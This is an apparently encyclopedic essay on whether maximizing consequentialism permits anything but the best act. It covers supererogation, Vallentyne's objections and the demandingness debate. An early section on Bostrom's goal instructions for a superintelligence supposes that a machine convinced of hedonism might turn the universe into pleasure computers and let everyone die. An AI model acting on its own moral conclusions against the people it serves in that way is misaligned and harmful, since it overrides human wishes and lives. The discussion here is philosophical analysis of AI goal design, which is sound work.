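# Does Maximizing Consequentialism Permit Anything but the Best Act?

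## What permissible, required and best mean

Maximizing consequentialism is the view that an act is permissible if and only if no available alternative has better consequences. It is one version of consequentialism, the broader view that the moral standing of an act depends only on consequences. The classic form of consequentialism is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who held that the consequences that count are pleasure and pain.

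The maximizing rule is about which acts are permissible. But when one act has better consequences than all the others, the rule makes the others wrong, so the only permissible act is also required. Most people believe that morality allows more choice than that. In the glossary to his book *Commonsense Consequentialism*, Douglas Portmore, a philosopher who defends a kind of consequentialism closer to ordinary moral opinion, calls this the "basic belief" that in most typical choices, the relevant reasons permit any of numerous alternatives. Either that belief is badly mistaken, or maximizing consequentialism is false, or the rule permits more than it seems to.

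### Two instructions for a superintelligence

The question also has a practical side in work on artificial intelligence. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) asks which final goal people should give to a machine far more intelligent than they are, supposing they already knew how to give it any goal. He doubts that anyone could write down the correct values directly. Even someone certain that pleasure is the only good would have to settle whether "higher" pleasures come before lower ones, how to weigh intensity and duration, and whether two exact copies of a brain state contain twice the pleasure of one. He therefore turns to goals that leave part of the moral thinking to the machine.

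His main example is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that the machine should do what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Under the proposal, the machine should act only where it can predict those idealized wishes fairly confidently and they broadly agree.

Even idealized wishes might be bad. Bostrom therefore considers the rightness instruction, which tells the machine to do what is morally right and relies on its superior intellect to work out what that is. This would stop the machine from carrying out wishes that turned out to be odious, and spare the designers from deciding whose wishes to count. But the morally right act might not be what people want, or would want if they were wiser, and it might be extremely harmful to them.

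So he looks to a milder instruction, based on permissibility. The machine considers only the acts that are morally permissible for it, and among these it should "take one that humanity's CEV would prefer". It must shut itself down in a controlled way if part of the instruction has no clear meaning, if there are no objective moral truths, or if people acted wrongly in building a machine with this goal.

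How much room the instruction leaves for human wishes depends on which moral theory is true. Bostrom writes that it may leave ample room if ethics is satisficing, meaning that any act is permissible so long as it conforms to a few basic moral constraints. It may leave little or no room if ethics is maximizing, for example because only acts with the best consequences are permissible. He illustrates the second case with hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad. A machine that knew hedonistic consequentialism to be true might convert the reachable universe into computers running pleasurable experiences, and everyone would probably die, since human brains are not the most efficient way of producing pleasure. Bostrom would rather keep one galaxy for humans and animals, a preference that the mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*,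 finds hard to reconcile with taking morality seriously.

Bostrom's remark about satisficing and maximizing ethics is brief, and he hedges both halves with "may". He also does not say when a maximizing theory would leave "little" room and when it would leave "no" room, which are quite different results. In the literature on consequentialism, a satisficing theory usually permits any act whose consequences are good enough. Bostrom's description is looser, and would also fit a theory that gives people a handful of prohibitions and no requirement about how much good they do.

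The designers also can't assume that the true theory is lenient. Bostrom cites a 2009 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which 23.6% accepted or leaned toward consequentialism. The figures were 25.9% for deontology, which holds that some duties bind people even when breaking them would do more good, and 18.2% for virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Bostrom doesn't report how many of the consequentialists were maximizers, and the survey may not have covered this. He adds in an endnote that what would matter in practice is the probability the machine itself assigned to each theory.

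### One evening, three acts

Suppose Maya has promised a neighbour, who is at home after an operation, to collect his prescription on her way back from work. She has three options. She can go straight home without the medicine, deliver it and then go home, or deliver it and stay to cook him dinner. These acts are alternatives in Portmore's sense because they are open to the same person at the same time, she cannot do two of them together, and she has to do one.

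The consequences of an act are whatever comes about because the agent did it. For Maya they include the neighbour's pain during the night, the meal, and her own tiredness and lost evening. Consequentialists disagree about what makes consequences good or bad. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's *Consequentialism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes theories that count only pleasure and pain, theories that count the satisfaction of preferences, and theories that add goods such as knowledge, friendship and fairness. Any of these theories will do here, provided it ranks Maya's three possible evenings. Suppose that cooking dinner has the best consequences, even counting her lost evening, that handing over the medicine comes next, and that going straight home is worst.

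That ranking alone does not settle what Maya may do. Act consequentialism is the family of views on which an act's moral standing depends on how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. According to the summary of *varieties of consequentialism* on PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, a consequentialist ranks outcomes and then derives the status of acts from the ranking, and consequentialists disagree about whether the second step has to be a maximizing one. Someone could agree that dinner is the best thing Maya can do and still deny that she acts wrongly by leaving the medicine at the door. A consequentialist needs a cut-off in the ranking to say which acts are wrong, and maximizing consequentialism puts it at the top, so that any act short of the best is wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, of which maximizing is one.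 Most pairs of them are logically independent, so a philosopher can give up the maximizing claim without giving up, say, the claim that everyone's welfare counts equally.

Most people would probably say that it is wrong, or impermissible, for Maya to go home without the medicine, because she promised, he needs it, and nothing excuses her. They would also say that handing it over and leaving is permissible, and so is staying to cook. On this view, at least two of the acts are permissible, so Maya has a moral option, meaning that she may choose between them.

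An act is required, or obligatory, when it is the only permissible alternative. If Maya had to catch a train and could not stay, handing over the medicine would be required, since the only other thing she could do would be wrong. A required act is therefore also permissible, although people seldom say that someone "may" do what she has to do. Logicians therefore distinguish "permissible" from "optional". The traditional scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* has five statuses: obligatory, permissible, impermissible, omissible and optional. An omissible act is one the agent may leave undone, and an optional act is both permissible and omissible. Cooking dinner is optional for Maya, while burgling the pharmacy would be omissible but not optional, because it is impermissible.

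Cooking dinner, unlike handing over the medicine, is also supererogatory, meaning that it is not required but is morally better than some other permissible act. Such acts are often described as "beyond the call of duty", and the International Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Supererogation* (2013) compares them to extra credit at school. Modern debate about the idea began with J. O. Urmson's 1958 article "Saints and Heroes". Urmson argued that the old division of acts into obligatory, permitted and prohibited left out acts like that of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. The soldier has no duty to do this, but calling his act merely "permitted" groups it with trivial acts like scratching his nose.

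Whether Maya's dinner counts as supererogatory is disputed. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), David Heyd distinguishes a wide definition, which includes small favours and acts of politeness, from a narrow one, which covers only acts of special moral merit. He thinks the narrow definition better captures why the category matters. For counting permissible acts, the wide definition is more useful because it requires only that one permissible act be morally better than another, not that the better act be heroic or praiseworthy. Portmore calls the less good act in such a pair "merely permissible", and handing over the medicine and going home is an example.

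Maximizing consequentialism redraws this picture, given the ranking above:

| Maya's act | Ordinary moral opinion | Maximizing consequentialism |
|---|---|---|
| Go home without the medicine | Wrong | Wrong |
| Hand over the medicine and leave | Merely permissible | Wrong |
| Hand it over and cook dinner | Supererogatory | Required |

### Two senses of "right"

The word "right" is more ambiguous than these terms because people use it in two ways. Sometimes it just means "not wrong". At other times, as in "she did the right thing", it suggests that there was only one thing to do and the agent had to do it. On the ordinary view of Maya's evening, two acts are right in the sense of "permissible" and none is right in the sense of "required".

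Philosophers' definitions have the same ambiguity. Sinnott-Armstrong states classic act consequentialism as the view that an act is right if and only if it produces more net good than any incompatible act the agent could do. Bostrom defines hedonistic consequentialism as the view that an act is right "(and morally permissible)" if and only if no other feasible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The two formulas agree whenever one act is better than all the rest. When two acts tie for best, neither is right by the classic formula, because neither produces more good than the other. Both are right by Bostrom's. The classic wording makes sense as an account of what is required, since nobody has to do one of two equally good acts rather than the other. As an account of what is permissible it would be absurd, because it would make every act wrong whenever there was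 a tie for best. The definition of maximizing consequentialism at the head of this section is an account of permissibility and follows the "no alternative is better" pattern.

The ambiguity also matters for the rightness instruction. If "right" means "required", the machine has no guidance when morality requires no particular act. If it means "permissible", the machine may do any of several acts and has no guidance about which to choose. Bostrom addresses this problem in an endnote on supererogation, where he imagines that many acts are "morally right—in the sense of being morally permissible" while some are morally better than others. The machine could then aim for the morally best of them. Or it could choose the one that humanity's CEV would prefer, in which case it would never do wrong and might protect human interests better. This last option is in effect the permissibility instruction.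 The two instructions therefore differ in how the machine should choose among permissible acts, so they amount to the same thing when only one act is permissible.

### Setting ignorance aside

An obvious objection to any such rule is that nobody can know all the consequences of an act. Sinnott-Armstrong gives the case of Alice, who buys a bus ticket home for a runaway teenager. The bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. If actual consequences determine whether an act is wrong, Alice acted wrongly, although she had every reason to think she was helping. Some utilitarians accept this and say her wrong act was blameless. Others judge an act by its foreseeable or likely consequences instead.

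Consequentialists also commonly answer that their rule is a standard for judging acts, not a method that people should consciously apply before acting. Sinnott-Armstrong compares it to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball even though a golfer doesn't calculate forces before she swings. The distinction also bears on the machine. Bostrom asks that the machine use the objective sense of "permissible" when it judges whether people acted permissibly in creating it, because it would presumably know more than its makers did. In that sense, a doctor who prescribes a drug acts wrongly if the patient is allergic to it, even if she doesn't know about the allergy.

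These are real problems about which act is best, or about whether a person can find that out, but the puzzle about permission would remain even if all of them were solved. We can therefore assume that agents know what would follow from each alternative. This is unrealistic for Maya, whose neighbour might turn out to be allergic to her cooking, but it ensures that any trouble comes from the rule and not from her ignorance. The puzzle also arises without this assumption, because a consequentialist who ranks acts by their expected consequences (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) still has to say whether anything below the top is permissible.

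Any moral view that sorts acts into wrong and not wrong can be assessed by the size of its permissible set, which contains the alternatives open to an agent in a given choice that the view does not count as wrong. If the set has one member, that act is required. If it has two or more, the agent has a moral option, and only then can any of her acts be supererogatory. If it is empty, she does wrong whatever she does, and philosophers call her situation a moral dilemma. Counting acts is slightly crude, since ten permissible acts that hardly differ may give a person less freedom than two that differ a great deal. But it exactly separates views that permit one act from views that permit more than one, which is the difference that matters most. Maya's permissible set has two members on the ordinary view and one on the maximizing view.

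## The rule that permits only the best act

The ranking of Maya's three possible evenings was enough to show what the maximizing rule does in one case. A general statement takes a little notation. Let S be the set of alternatives open to an agent in a given choice, and for each act x in S let V(x) be the value of its consequences. Maximizing consequentialism then makes this claim:

An act x in S is permissible if and only if there is no act y in S such that V(y) > V(x).

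G. E. Moore came close to this wording in *Ethics* (1912), where he set out a version of utilitarianism to examine it. He imagined all acts ranked by their balance of pleasure over pain, counting every effect, however remote, on every being that can feel. On the theory he describes, an act is right if the agent could have done nothing else that would have caused more pleasure, and wrong otherwise. The general rule replaces pleasure with V.

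### Nora's bonus

Suppose Nora has received a bonus. She can keep all of it (A), give a little (B), a lot (C), or nearly all of it (D) to a good charity, or give as much as in C to a worse charity (E). Both charities help the same people, but the worse one does half as much good with the same money. The table measures benefits and costs in the same units, so the net value of an act is the benefit to others minus the cost to Nora. Later sections refer to this choice as "the giving example".

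| Act | Benefit to others | Cost to Nora | Net value | Shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| B: give a little | 40 | 2 | 38 | 44 |
| C: give much | 80 | 10 | 70 | 12 |
| D: give nearly all | 100 | 18 | 82 | 0 |
| E: give as much as C to a worse charity | 40 | 10 | 30 | 52 |

D has the highest net value, so the maximizing rule permits only D. Nora acts wrongly if she keeps her bonus, and also if she gives much of it to a good charity.

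This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Suppose some act m in S is better than every other act in S. Nothing in S has a greater value than m, so m is permissible. Every other act in S has a lower value than m, so none of them is permissible. Therefore m is the only permissible act in S, which is what it means for m to be required.

The proof requires V(m) to be greater than V(x), but by any amount, so C would still be wrong if its net value were 81.99. Portmore gives an extreme example in his chapter on consequentialism for the *Bloomsbury Handbook of Ethics*. He imagines a happy world in which one man's blood could be made into a drug that would give each of the other 8,000,000,001 people one "utile", the mildest of pleasures for the briefest of moments. Extracting the blood would kill him, and he would lose exactly eight billion utiles. His death would produce one utile more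 than his survival, so the utilitarian version of the rule requires him to die.

A maximizer can still say that some wrong acts are worse than others. Portmore assumes that impermissibility doesn't come in degrees but that the badness of impermissible acts does. Nora falls 82 units short if she keeps everything and 12 units short if she gives much, so the first act is far worse, although both are wrong.

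Bostrom's wish to keep the Milky Way for humans and animals faces the same difficulty. He defends the plan as "nearly-as-great" a good in fractional terms, since a hundred billion other galaxies would still be devoted to pleasure. Häggström replies that those galaxies would be the same on either plan, so only the Milky Way matters to the choice, which might be between 10²⁴ thriving beings and 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. For a maximizer, the plan is wrong if it has any less value, whichever of them measures the loss correctly. Bostrom accepts that preferring it means not always putting moral permissibility first.

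### Why the two instructions coincide

The permissibility instruction uses the idealized wishes of humanity as a second criterion, for choosing within the permissible set. A coin toss or Nora's own taste, for example, could be used instead. The criterion only has to always pick a member of the set it is applied to, and nothing outside it.

Any such criterion selects m from a set whose only member is m. So if maximizing consequentialism is true and a single act is best, a machine with the permissibility instruction does that act, whatever humanity would wish. A machine with the rightness instruction behaves the same way, since m is the only act that is right in either sense of the word. In the giving example, Nora might most want to do C, but an instruction to do whichever permissible act she prefers would still lead to D.

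This partly clarifies Bostrom's remark that a maximizing theory may leave "little or no" room for human wishes. It leaves none when a single act is best, but may leave a little when several acts tie for best, because the second criterion can then choose between them.

The second step of the proof does not depend on consequentialism, since a theory of strict duties would have the same effect in any choice where it permitted only one act. But the maximizing rule permits only one act whenever one is better than all the rest, which is nearly always the case if value is finely graded.

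### What the proof assumes

Anyone who thinks that Nora may do more than one of the five acts has to reject at least one of six assumptions:

- There is a settled list of alternatives. If Nora could not give more than in C, then C would be required, although its consequences would be no better than before.
- The ranking is complete, meaning that of any two acts, either one is better or they are equally good. Representing value by a single number guarantees this. Without it, the wording of the rule matters. If a permissible act had to be at least as good as every alternative, two acts that could not be ranked against each other would both be wrong. If it only has to have no better alternative, both may be permissible.
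- One act is at the top. Moore thought it "rash" to claim that ties never occur in practice, and in some choices there may be no best act at all.
- The cut-off is at the top of the ranking, not somewhere below D.
- The agent's costs have no separate weight. In the table, one unit of cost to Nora cancels exactly one unit of benefit to someone else.
- "Not best" means "wrong". Norcross (2006) points out that the amount of good an act does, compared with its alternatives, is a matter of degree, and asks why a consequentialist should expect wrongness to be any different. He would evaluate acts only in terms that admit of degrees, which leaves no line to draw anywhere.

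### The case for maximizing

Act E gives the simplest reason for placing the cut-off at the top. Nora would give up exactly as much by choosing E as by choosing C, but would do half as much good for the same people. Nobody is better off if she chooses E, so it is hard to see why morality would allow it. Joe Slater writes in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy* that philosophers have widely rejected satisficing theories for more than twenty years, and that many find them wildly implausible because they permit gratuitously sub-optimal acts.

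But the thought supports less than maximizers need. E is the only one of the five acts that Nora could replace with another without making anyone worse off. If she does C instead of D, other people are 20 units worse off and she is 8 units better off. Whether she may do that depends on whether she may care more about her own 8 units than about the same amount of someone else's welfare. The comparison between C and E doesn't settle that.

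A maximizer could appeal instead to the people who would go without help. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart makes a related complaint in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), where he thinks deontologists need to answer a charge of heartlessness, since they seem to prefer abstract conformity to a rule over preventing avoidable suffering. The charge would apply to Nora only in part. If she does C, some avoidable suffering continues, and she can't say that a moral rule forbade her to give more. But she is protecting her own interests rather than a principle, which is easier to understand, though it may be no easier to justify.

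Moore gave a more ambitious argument in the chapter *Ethics in Relation to Conduct* of his earlier book *Principia Ethica* (1903). He claimed that to call an act our duty is to say that it is unique in value. This can't mean that the act is the only valuable thing in the world, or the most valuable, because there are many duties and that couldn't be true of each of them. So it must mean that the whole world will be better if the agent does the act than if she takes any alternative.

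Even if Moore's argument works, it shows that an act is a duty only if it is best. The maximizing rule also needs the converse, that an act is a duty whenever it is best. Someone who thinks that Nora has no duty to choose among B, C and D can accept the first claim and reject the second. Moore does assert the converse when he says that calling it better not to have done an act is "obviously equivalent" to saying that the agent ought not to have done it, but someone who thinks C is permissible will not find this obvious. The argument's starting point is also open to doubt, because an act might be a duty because of a promise rather than its value.

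### Vallentyne's case against

Peter Vallentyne sets out a more careful argument for maximizing, in order to reject it, in *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism* (2006). He cites Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality* (1989) as an example of the argument, which has three premises:

1. An act is permissible only if moral reasons support it better than any alternative.
2. The value of an act's consequences is always a moral reason for doing it.
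3. Nothing else is a moral reason, except perhaps some prior constraints, such as a ban on killing innocent people.

It follows that, within any such constraints, an act is permissible only if it has the best consequences.

Vallentyne replies by distinguishing two kinds of moral reason. "Insistent" reasons bear on whether an act is permissible, while "non-insistent" reasons bear only on whether it is morally more desirable. For example, he has a moral reason to wrap his wife's birthday present carefully, because she would be happier, but under normal conditions he does nothing wrong if he wraps it badly. The first premise is plausible only if it concerns insistent reasons, so the second must concern them too. On that reading, the second premise implies that any improvement in the consequences, however small and however good things already are, counts toward making the lesser act wrong. Many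 people would deny this and hold that improvements no longer give insistent reasons once the consequences are good enough.

Vallentyne accepts the third premise but also doubts the first, since an act might need only adequate support from insistent reasons to be permissible. A maximizer could object that settling for less than the best-supported act is irrational. Vallentyne answers that morality may not respond to reasons as prudence does, and that some philosophers think even rational self-interest requires only a good enough choice.

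These replies weaken the argument without refuting the rule, as Vallentyne himself says. The distinction between insistent and non-insistent reasons also can't settle a disagreement about Nora. Anyone who thinks she may do C will say that the 12 extra units in D give her a non-insistent reason, and a maximizer will say that the reason is insistent. Each is restating a view about whether C is wrong. The case against maximizing therefore has to rest on what the rule implies.

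One of Vallentyne's complaints is that the rule permits too much, because it allows an agent to kill an innocent person if this would make a million happy people slightly happier. He thinks people have rights that limit how anyone may promote value. Adding such rights would change which acts are permissible but would not by itself create moral options. If D involved stealing, a right against theft would make it impermissible, and an agent who had to maximize within the limits would be required to do C.

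His other objections are that the rule permits too little. It often requires agents to sacrifice too much of their own well-being, which is the demandingness objection. It also leaves them too little moral freedom, meaning too few permissible acts to choose from, and it allows no supererogatory acts, which go beyond duty. Only one of Nora's five possible acts is permissible. Neither giving nearly all of her bonus nor giving much of it is supererogatory, because the first is her duty and the second is wrong.

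Vallentyne shows that a theory can face one of these problems without the others. Ethical egoism permits an act if and only if it is best for the agent, so it never requires excessive sacrifice. But it leaves people almost no freedom, since usually only one act is best for them. He also invents a "wildly implausible" theory that permits only acts that rank in the bottom 30% for the agent's own well-being. This theory allows plenty of choice but requires terrible sacrifices. The loss of freedom is therefore a separate complaint, and reducing the sacrifices a rule requires would not necessarily answer it. In *Consequentialist Options*, Jussi Suikkanen also discusses the complaint about freedom and finds earlier consequentialist replies unsatisfactory.

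The objections also depend on the theory of value. Suppose that outcomes could only be good (significantly better than the status quo), bad (significantly worse), or neutral. Many acts would then tie for best, and a maximizer could permit all of them. The same would happen if most outcomes could not be ranked against one another. In either case, agents would have more freedom and could usually avoid large sacrifices, provided the theory wasn't biased against their interests.

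Supererogation would still be impossible, because no permissible act would be better than any other. Vallentyne finds only one way to avoid this, which is to use one kind of value to decide which acts are permissible and another to decide which permissible acts are better. He thinks this highly implausible, but he considers the lack of supererogation the weakest of his objections to maximizing.

Vallentyne concludes that morality requires people to promote value sufficiently, within the limits set by rights, but does not require them to maximize it. He calls his objections "merely presumptive at best", because they rely on common-sense beliefs about options and rights that defenders of consequentialism such as Kagan have challenged.

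## The objection that the rule demands too much

In the giving example, the maximizing rule permits only one act, which requires Nora to give up 18 units of her own good. Someone who has just received a bonus can probably bear that. But the rule applies to everything she does with her money and time, and the demandingness objection is that no true moral view could require so much sacrifice.

### From one pond to many

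Most discussions go back to Peter Singer, who thinks that the demand is real and that people ought to meet it. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, was writing about East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into refugees. He imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. He could wade in and save the child, though he would muddy his clothes, and almost everyone agrees that he must. Singer explains this by the principle that anyone who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. The principle applies regardless of how far away the victim is or how many other people could help, so it also covers giving to famine relief.

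If Nora gives $1,000 and saves someone from starving, another person will be starving the next day, and the argument for a second gift is as strong as the argument for the first. She may stop only when another gift would harm her as much as it would help anyone else, which might not happen until she was as poor as the people she was helping. The same reasoning applies to her time. It is wrong for her to spend an evening watching television if she could do more good at the food bank, and wrong to volunteer there if she could do still more by delivering medical aid in Africa.

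Critics of the rule turn this reasoning around. Bruder and Tanyi (2014), in *Overdemanding Consequentialism?*, set out the objection formally, and in a shorter version it has three premises:

1. The maximizing rule requires people to go on making sacrifices until a further sacrifice would cost them more than it benefited others.
2. This requirement is unreasonable.
3. No acceptable moral theory makes unreasonable requirements.

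Bernard Williams gave an influential early statement of the objection in 1973, in the same book as Smart's defence of utilitarianism. His example is George, a chemist with strong moral objections to chemical and biological weapons, who is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who will work harder at it, so George could slow the weapons' development by accepting. Williams thinks it absurd to require George to set aside his deepest commitments because accepting would have better consequences.

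Thomas Hurka (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, argues that this case mixes two complaints. George thinks that it would be wrong for him or anyone else to take the job, which is a stronger claim than that he may refuse it. If he is right, the rule permits too much as well as demanding too much. On his view, too, he has only one permissible act, which is to refuse, so the case is poor evidence that people have moral options. Nora's case is better evidence, because nobody thinks it would be wrong for her to give nearly everything. The complaint about demands also doesn't depend on commitments as deep as George's, since a person who only wants to watch television can make it.

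### Asking less in practice

Some consequentialists deny the first premise. Sidgwick argued that people usually do the most good close to home, because they know much more about how to help themselves, their families and their friends than about how to help distant strangers. This is partly true, but Hurka points out that someone who can save either his own life or the lives of two strangers needs no special knowledge to see which is better. A well-off person also can't seriously doubt that $1,000 will do more for starving people than for his own family. The argument also relies on ignorance, which we have set aside. Nora knows what each charity would achieve, and D is still the best act.

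R. M. Hare and others argue that people who accept the maximizing rule as a standard shouldn't apply it case by case. Someone who tries to work out the best act every time will often get it wrong, so she may do more good by adopting a few simple rules and mostly sticking to them. These must be rules she can keep, which limits how demanding they can be. If Nora resolved to give away nearly all of every bonus, she might give up after a year, whereas she might keep making the smaller gift in B for decades.

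But the best rule for Nora to live by might still demand far more than the critics would accept, especially if few other people give and her gifts therefore make a large difference. The rule also wouldn't make B permissible in the choice the table describes, even if nobody should blame her for following a good habit. The critics claim that she is permitted to do less than the best, not that she should think and act as if she were.

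### Demanding and true

Other consequentialists accept the first premise and deny the second. They say that if hardly anyone lives up to the rule, the fault lies with people. Catherine Wilson suggested in 1993 that philosophers who defend a permission to do less may be trying to justify keeping their privileged position.

Kagan's *The Limits of Morality* gives a more theoretical defence. He begins with the claim, which he thinks all sides accept, that morality includes at least some duty to promote the good impartially. Anyone who wants a less demanding morality has to revise this duty or add something that limits it, and Kagan argues that none of the proposed revisions or additions can be justified. Hurka notes that this argument assumes they need a further justification. Someone could be more confident that Nora is permitted to do C than of any theory about why.

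Singer's defence relies more on judgements about cases, and it supports a weaker conclusion than the maximizing rule. The pond case shows that people must accept muddy clothes to save a child. To establish the full rule this way, Singer would need a case in which someone obviously has to give up both legs to save a child, or his life to save two, and there isn't one. Singer recognizes this. His argument could still show that people have a duty to make large donations, which would be a big change from ordinary opinion.

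Even that step is open to doubt. Suppose you are on your way to make an urgent donation that will save two lives, and you pass a drowning child. If saving the child were just one way of doing good, you would have to walk on. Many people think you should stop, and Fiona Woollard and others conclude that there is a separate and stronger duty to rescue someone in an emergency. We may then be able to infer little from the pond case about how much people must give to charity. The case is awkward for maximizers too, since their rule makes it wrong to stop.

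A defender of the rule might instead attack the judgement that its demands are unreasonable. Braddock (2013) argues in *Defusing the demandingness objection* that the factors that cause people to make such judgements are unreliable, so the judgements can't count against a moral theory.

### Joe's kidney and Sally's life

David Sobel (2007), in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, asks what the critics' judgements could be based on, without claiming that they are mistaken. In his example, Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Consequentialists say that Joe must give her the kidney, and critics say that this is too much to ask. But Sally could complain that a morality that allows Joe to refuse demands too much of her. If the size of the loss were what mattered, her complaint would be stronger, because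 she stands to lose her life and he stands to lose a kidney.

Critics therefore have to think that the costs a theory requires someone to bear matter more than the costs it allows to befall someone else. Consequentialists deny this. Sobel concludes that the objection can't be the basic reason for rejecting consequentialism, because it works only if the critic has already rejected consequentialism on this point. Kagan and Liam Murphy had made a related argument. Morality forbids a man to kill a rich uncle he dislikes, even though obeying may cost him a fortune, and hardly anyone calls that too demanding. The same cost seems excessive if he has to pay it to help a stranger.

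A morality that lets Nora keep everything saves her 18 units but leaves other people 100 units worse off than they could have been. *Is Consequentialism More Demanding?* (2016), a blog post that takes up Sobel's argument, concludes that "moderate" views about helping others burden the worst-off much more than consequentialism burdens the wealthy.

Portmore's case of the blood drug is harder for Sobel, because nobody who went without the drug would have as large a complaint as the man who dies for it. Sobel anticipates cases in which many people each gain a little from one person's large sacrifice, and replies that critics who rely on them must treat one large loss as worse than many small losses that add up to as much. That again means rejecting consequentialism on other grounds. Their view also wouldn't support the objection in the usual examples. Sally would lose more than Joe, so Joe would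 still have to give up his kidney.

Hurka replies to Sobel that how demanding a duty is depends on what the person who has it must give up, so what other people lose is irrelevant. He adds that this needn't involve the distinction between causing and allowing harm. If you could save your life only by killing an innocent person, the duty not to kill would require you to allow your own death, and some philosophers think that even this duty is sometimes too demanding. He also denies that the objection merely repeats the complaint that consequentialism permits too much. W. D. Ross held that there are separate duties not to kill, lie or break promises, but that people must do as much good as they can whenever none of these is at stake. His theory avoids that complaint but can still be extremely demanding.

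Hurka is right that the two complaints are different, but his answer is weaker against Sobel's main point, which concerns the costs a theory requires and the costs it permits. Sobel considers the suggestion that "demand" just means the costs a theory requires, and replies that someone would then have to explain why demands in this narrow sense are so important. Because the duty is Joe's, his lost kidney counts as a demand and Sally's death doesn't, but that doesn't explain why the kidney should matter more than her death.

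A critic might say no explanation is needed, because the judgement that Joe may keep his kidney is evidence in its own right. Tedesco (2011), in *Intuitions and the demands of consequentialism*, thinks Sobel's side may be begging the question too, since the dispute depends on how much weight such intuitions should have. Sobel allows that the objection may be a sign of a real problem with consequentialism, but he denies that the problem can be the size of the sacrifice.

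### If the best act is not the most reasonable

A consequentialist can also grant that the rule requires more than people have decisive reason to do. According to Portmore, many utilitarians, including Sidgwick and Singer, concede that people sometimes have sufficient reason to put their own interests ahead of the greater good. On this view, Nora acts wrongly if she does C, but not necessarily unreasonably. The third premise of the objection then looks doubtful, since morality might require more than reason does.

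In "Does Consequentialism Make Too Many Demands, or None at All?" (2006), Paul Hurley argues that this defence concedes too much. He holds that a moral requirement makes a demand on someone only if reasons support it. If Nora has no decisive reason to do D, consequentialists can still call C "wrong", but it's unclear that they are asking anything of her. Portmore thinks the defence loses more than it gains, because it keeps the standard of morality high by making morality less important in deciding what to do.

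Portmore rejects the defence for a stronger reason. He thinks morality necessarily has supreme rational authority, which rules out saying that Nora acts wrongly but reasonably. Someone who disagrees with him can say this, but D would still be the only act permissible for Nora, and it would no longer be obvious why she should care whether her act was permissible.

### Asking people

Bruder and Tanyi tested whether the intuition behind the second premise is as common as critics suppose. In their first experiment, 143 students and staff at a German university each read one of four stories in four versions. In one story, a newly qualified engineer can either build an orphanage in Africa, which nobody else will build, or take a job with a friend. Across the versions, the job ranges from an ordinary post to a very lucrative one that the engineer has always dreamed of. Participants said what they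 would do, what "the thing to do" was overall, and what morality demanded.

As helping required a greater sacrifice, more people thought there was better reason not to help. But even when the sacrifice was greatest, fewer than half thought so on average. The highest figure was 63%, for a story about giving away a large inheritance. In the versions requiring the greatest sacrifice, fewer than 28% thought both that there was better reason not to help and that morality didn't demand helping.

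In the second experiment, the experimenters asked 357 people to divide €100 between themselves and a UNICEF vaccination programme, and told them that one randomly chosen person's decision would be carried out. Before deciding, some participants listed things they could buy with the money, and some were led to believe that they had earned it by estimating the number of dots in a picture. Those in both groups thought it reasonable to keep a little under 60%, and chose to keep 67.5%. On average, participants thought that morality allowed them to keep only about 26%.

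Tanyi and Bruder (2014), in *Consequentialism and Its Demands*, report a larger study of 1,001 people who broadly matched the German adult population in gender, age and education. They dropped two of the eight stories because these provoked hardly any disagreement with consequentialism. In the versions of the other six that involved the greatest sacrifice, on average fewer than 55% of participants saw more reason to put themselves first, and fewer than 29% both thought this and denied that morality demanded the sacrifice. People with the least schooling were slightly more likely to put themselves first (about 45%, against 40% for everyone else).

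Tanyi and Bruder conclude that there is no widely shared intuition against consequentialist demands. They note that other research has found agreement of around 90% on some questions. They think many of their participants accept a consequentialist morality but believe other reasons can outweigh it, the combination that troubles Hurley.

These studies are careful, but they are better evidence about single sacrifices than about the maximizing rule. Participants in the larger study had to choose which of two acts was morally required, so they couldn't answer that both were permissible. Each story also involves only one sacrifice. In one, the reader can give her jacket to a freezing homeless person. Someone who says that she must do this has not agreed to a rule that might then require her to give away her jumper too. In the UNICEF experiment, the researchers assumed that a consequentialist would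 donate the money, yet the average participant thought she was morally permitted to keep a quarter of it.

The surveys also may not have measured intuitions. Tanyi and Bruder admit that the opinions people state may not be intuitions, and a later paper, *Consequentialist Demands, Intuitions and Experimental Methodology* (2020), is largely about how hard it is to test whether they are.

### Two weaker duties

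Some philosophers respond to the objection by weakening the duty to do good. Murphy proposes that people need do only as much as they would have to do if everyone did their part. He is concerned more with fairness than with the size of the sacrifice, and thinks one person's duty shouldn't grow because others neglect theirs. Suppose a small gift from each person with a bonus would be enough if they all gave what they should. Nora would then need to give only as much as in B, and doing C or D would be giving more than her share.

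In one counterexample to Murphy's proposal, you and another person could save someone's life by paying $10 each, but the other person refuses. On Murphy's view, you have no duty to pay the full $20, even though a life depends on it. His proposal can also be too demanding. If two people are drowning and only you can save them, but you would die doing so, the proposal still requires you to save them because there is no one to share the burden with.

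Brad Hooker's rule consequentialism makes a bigger change, because it does not judge an act by its own consequences. An act is right if it conforms to the set of rules that would have the best consequences if a large majority of people, say 90%, internalized them. Very demanding rules do badly on this test, since many people would not obey them and getting the others to obey would take vast resources. Hooker can therefore say that you need not give up your life to save two others.

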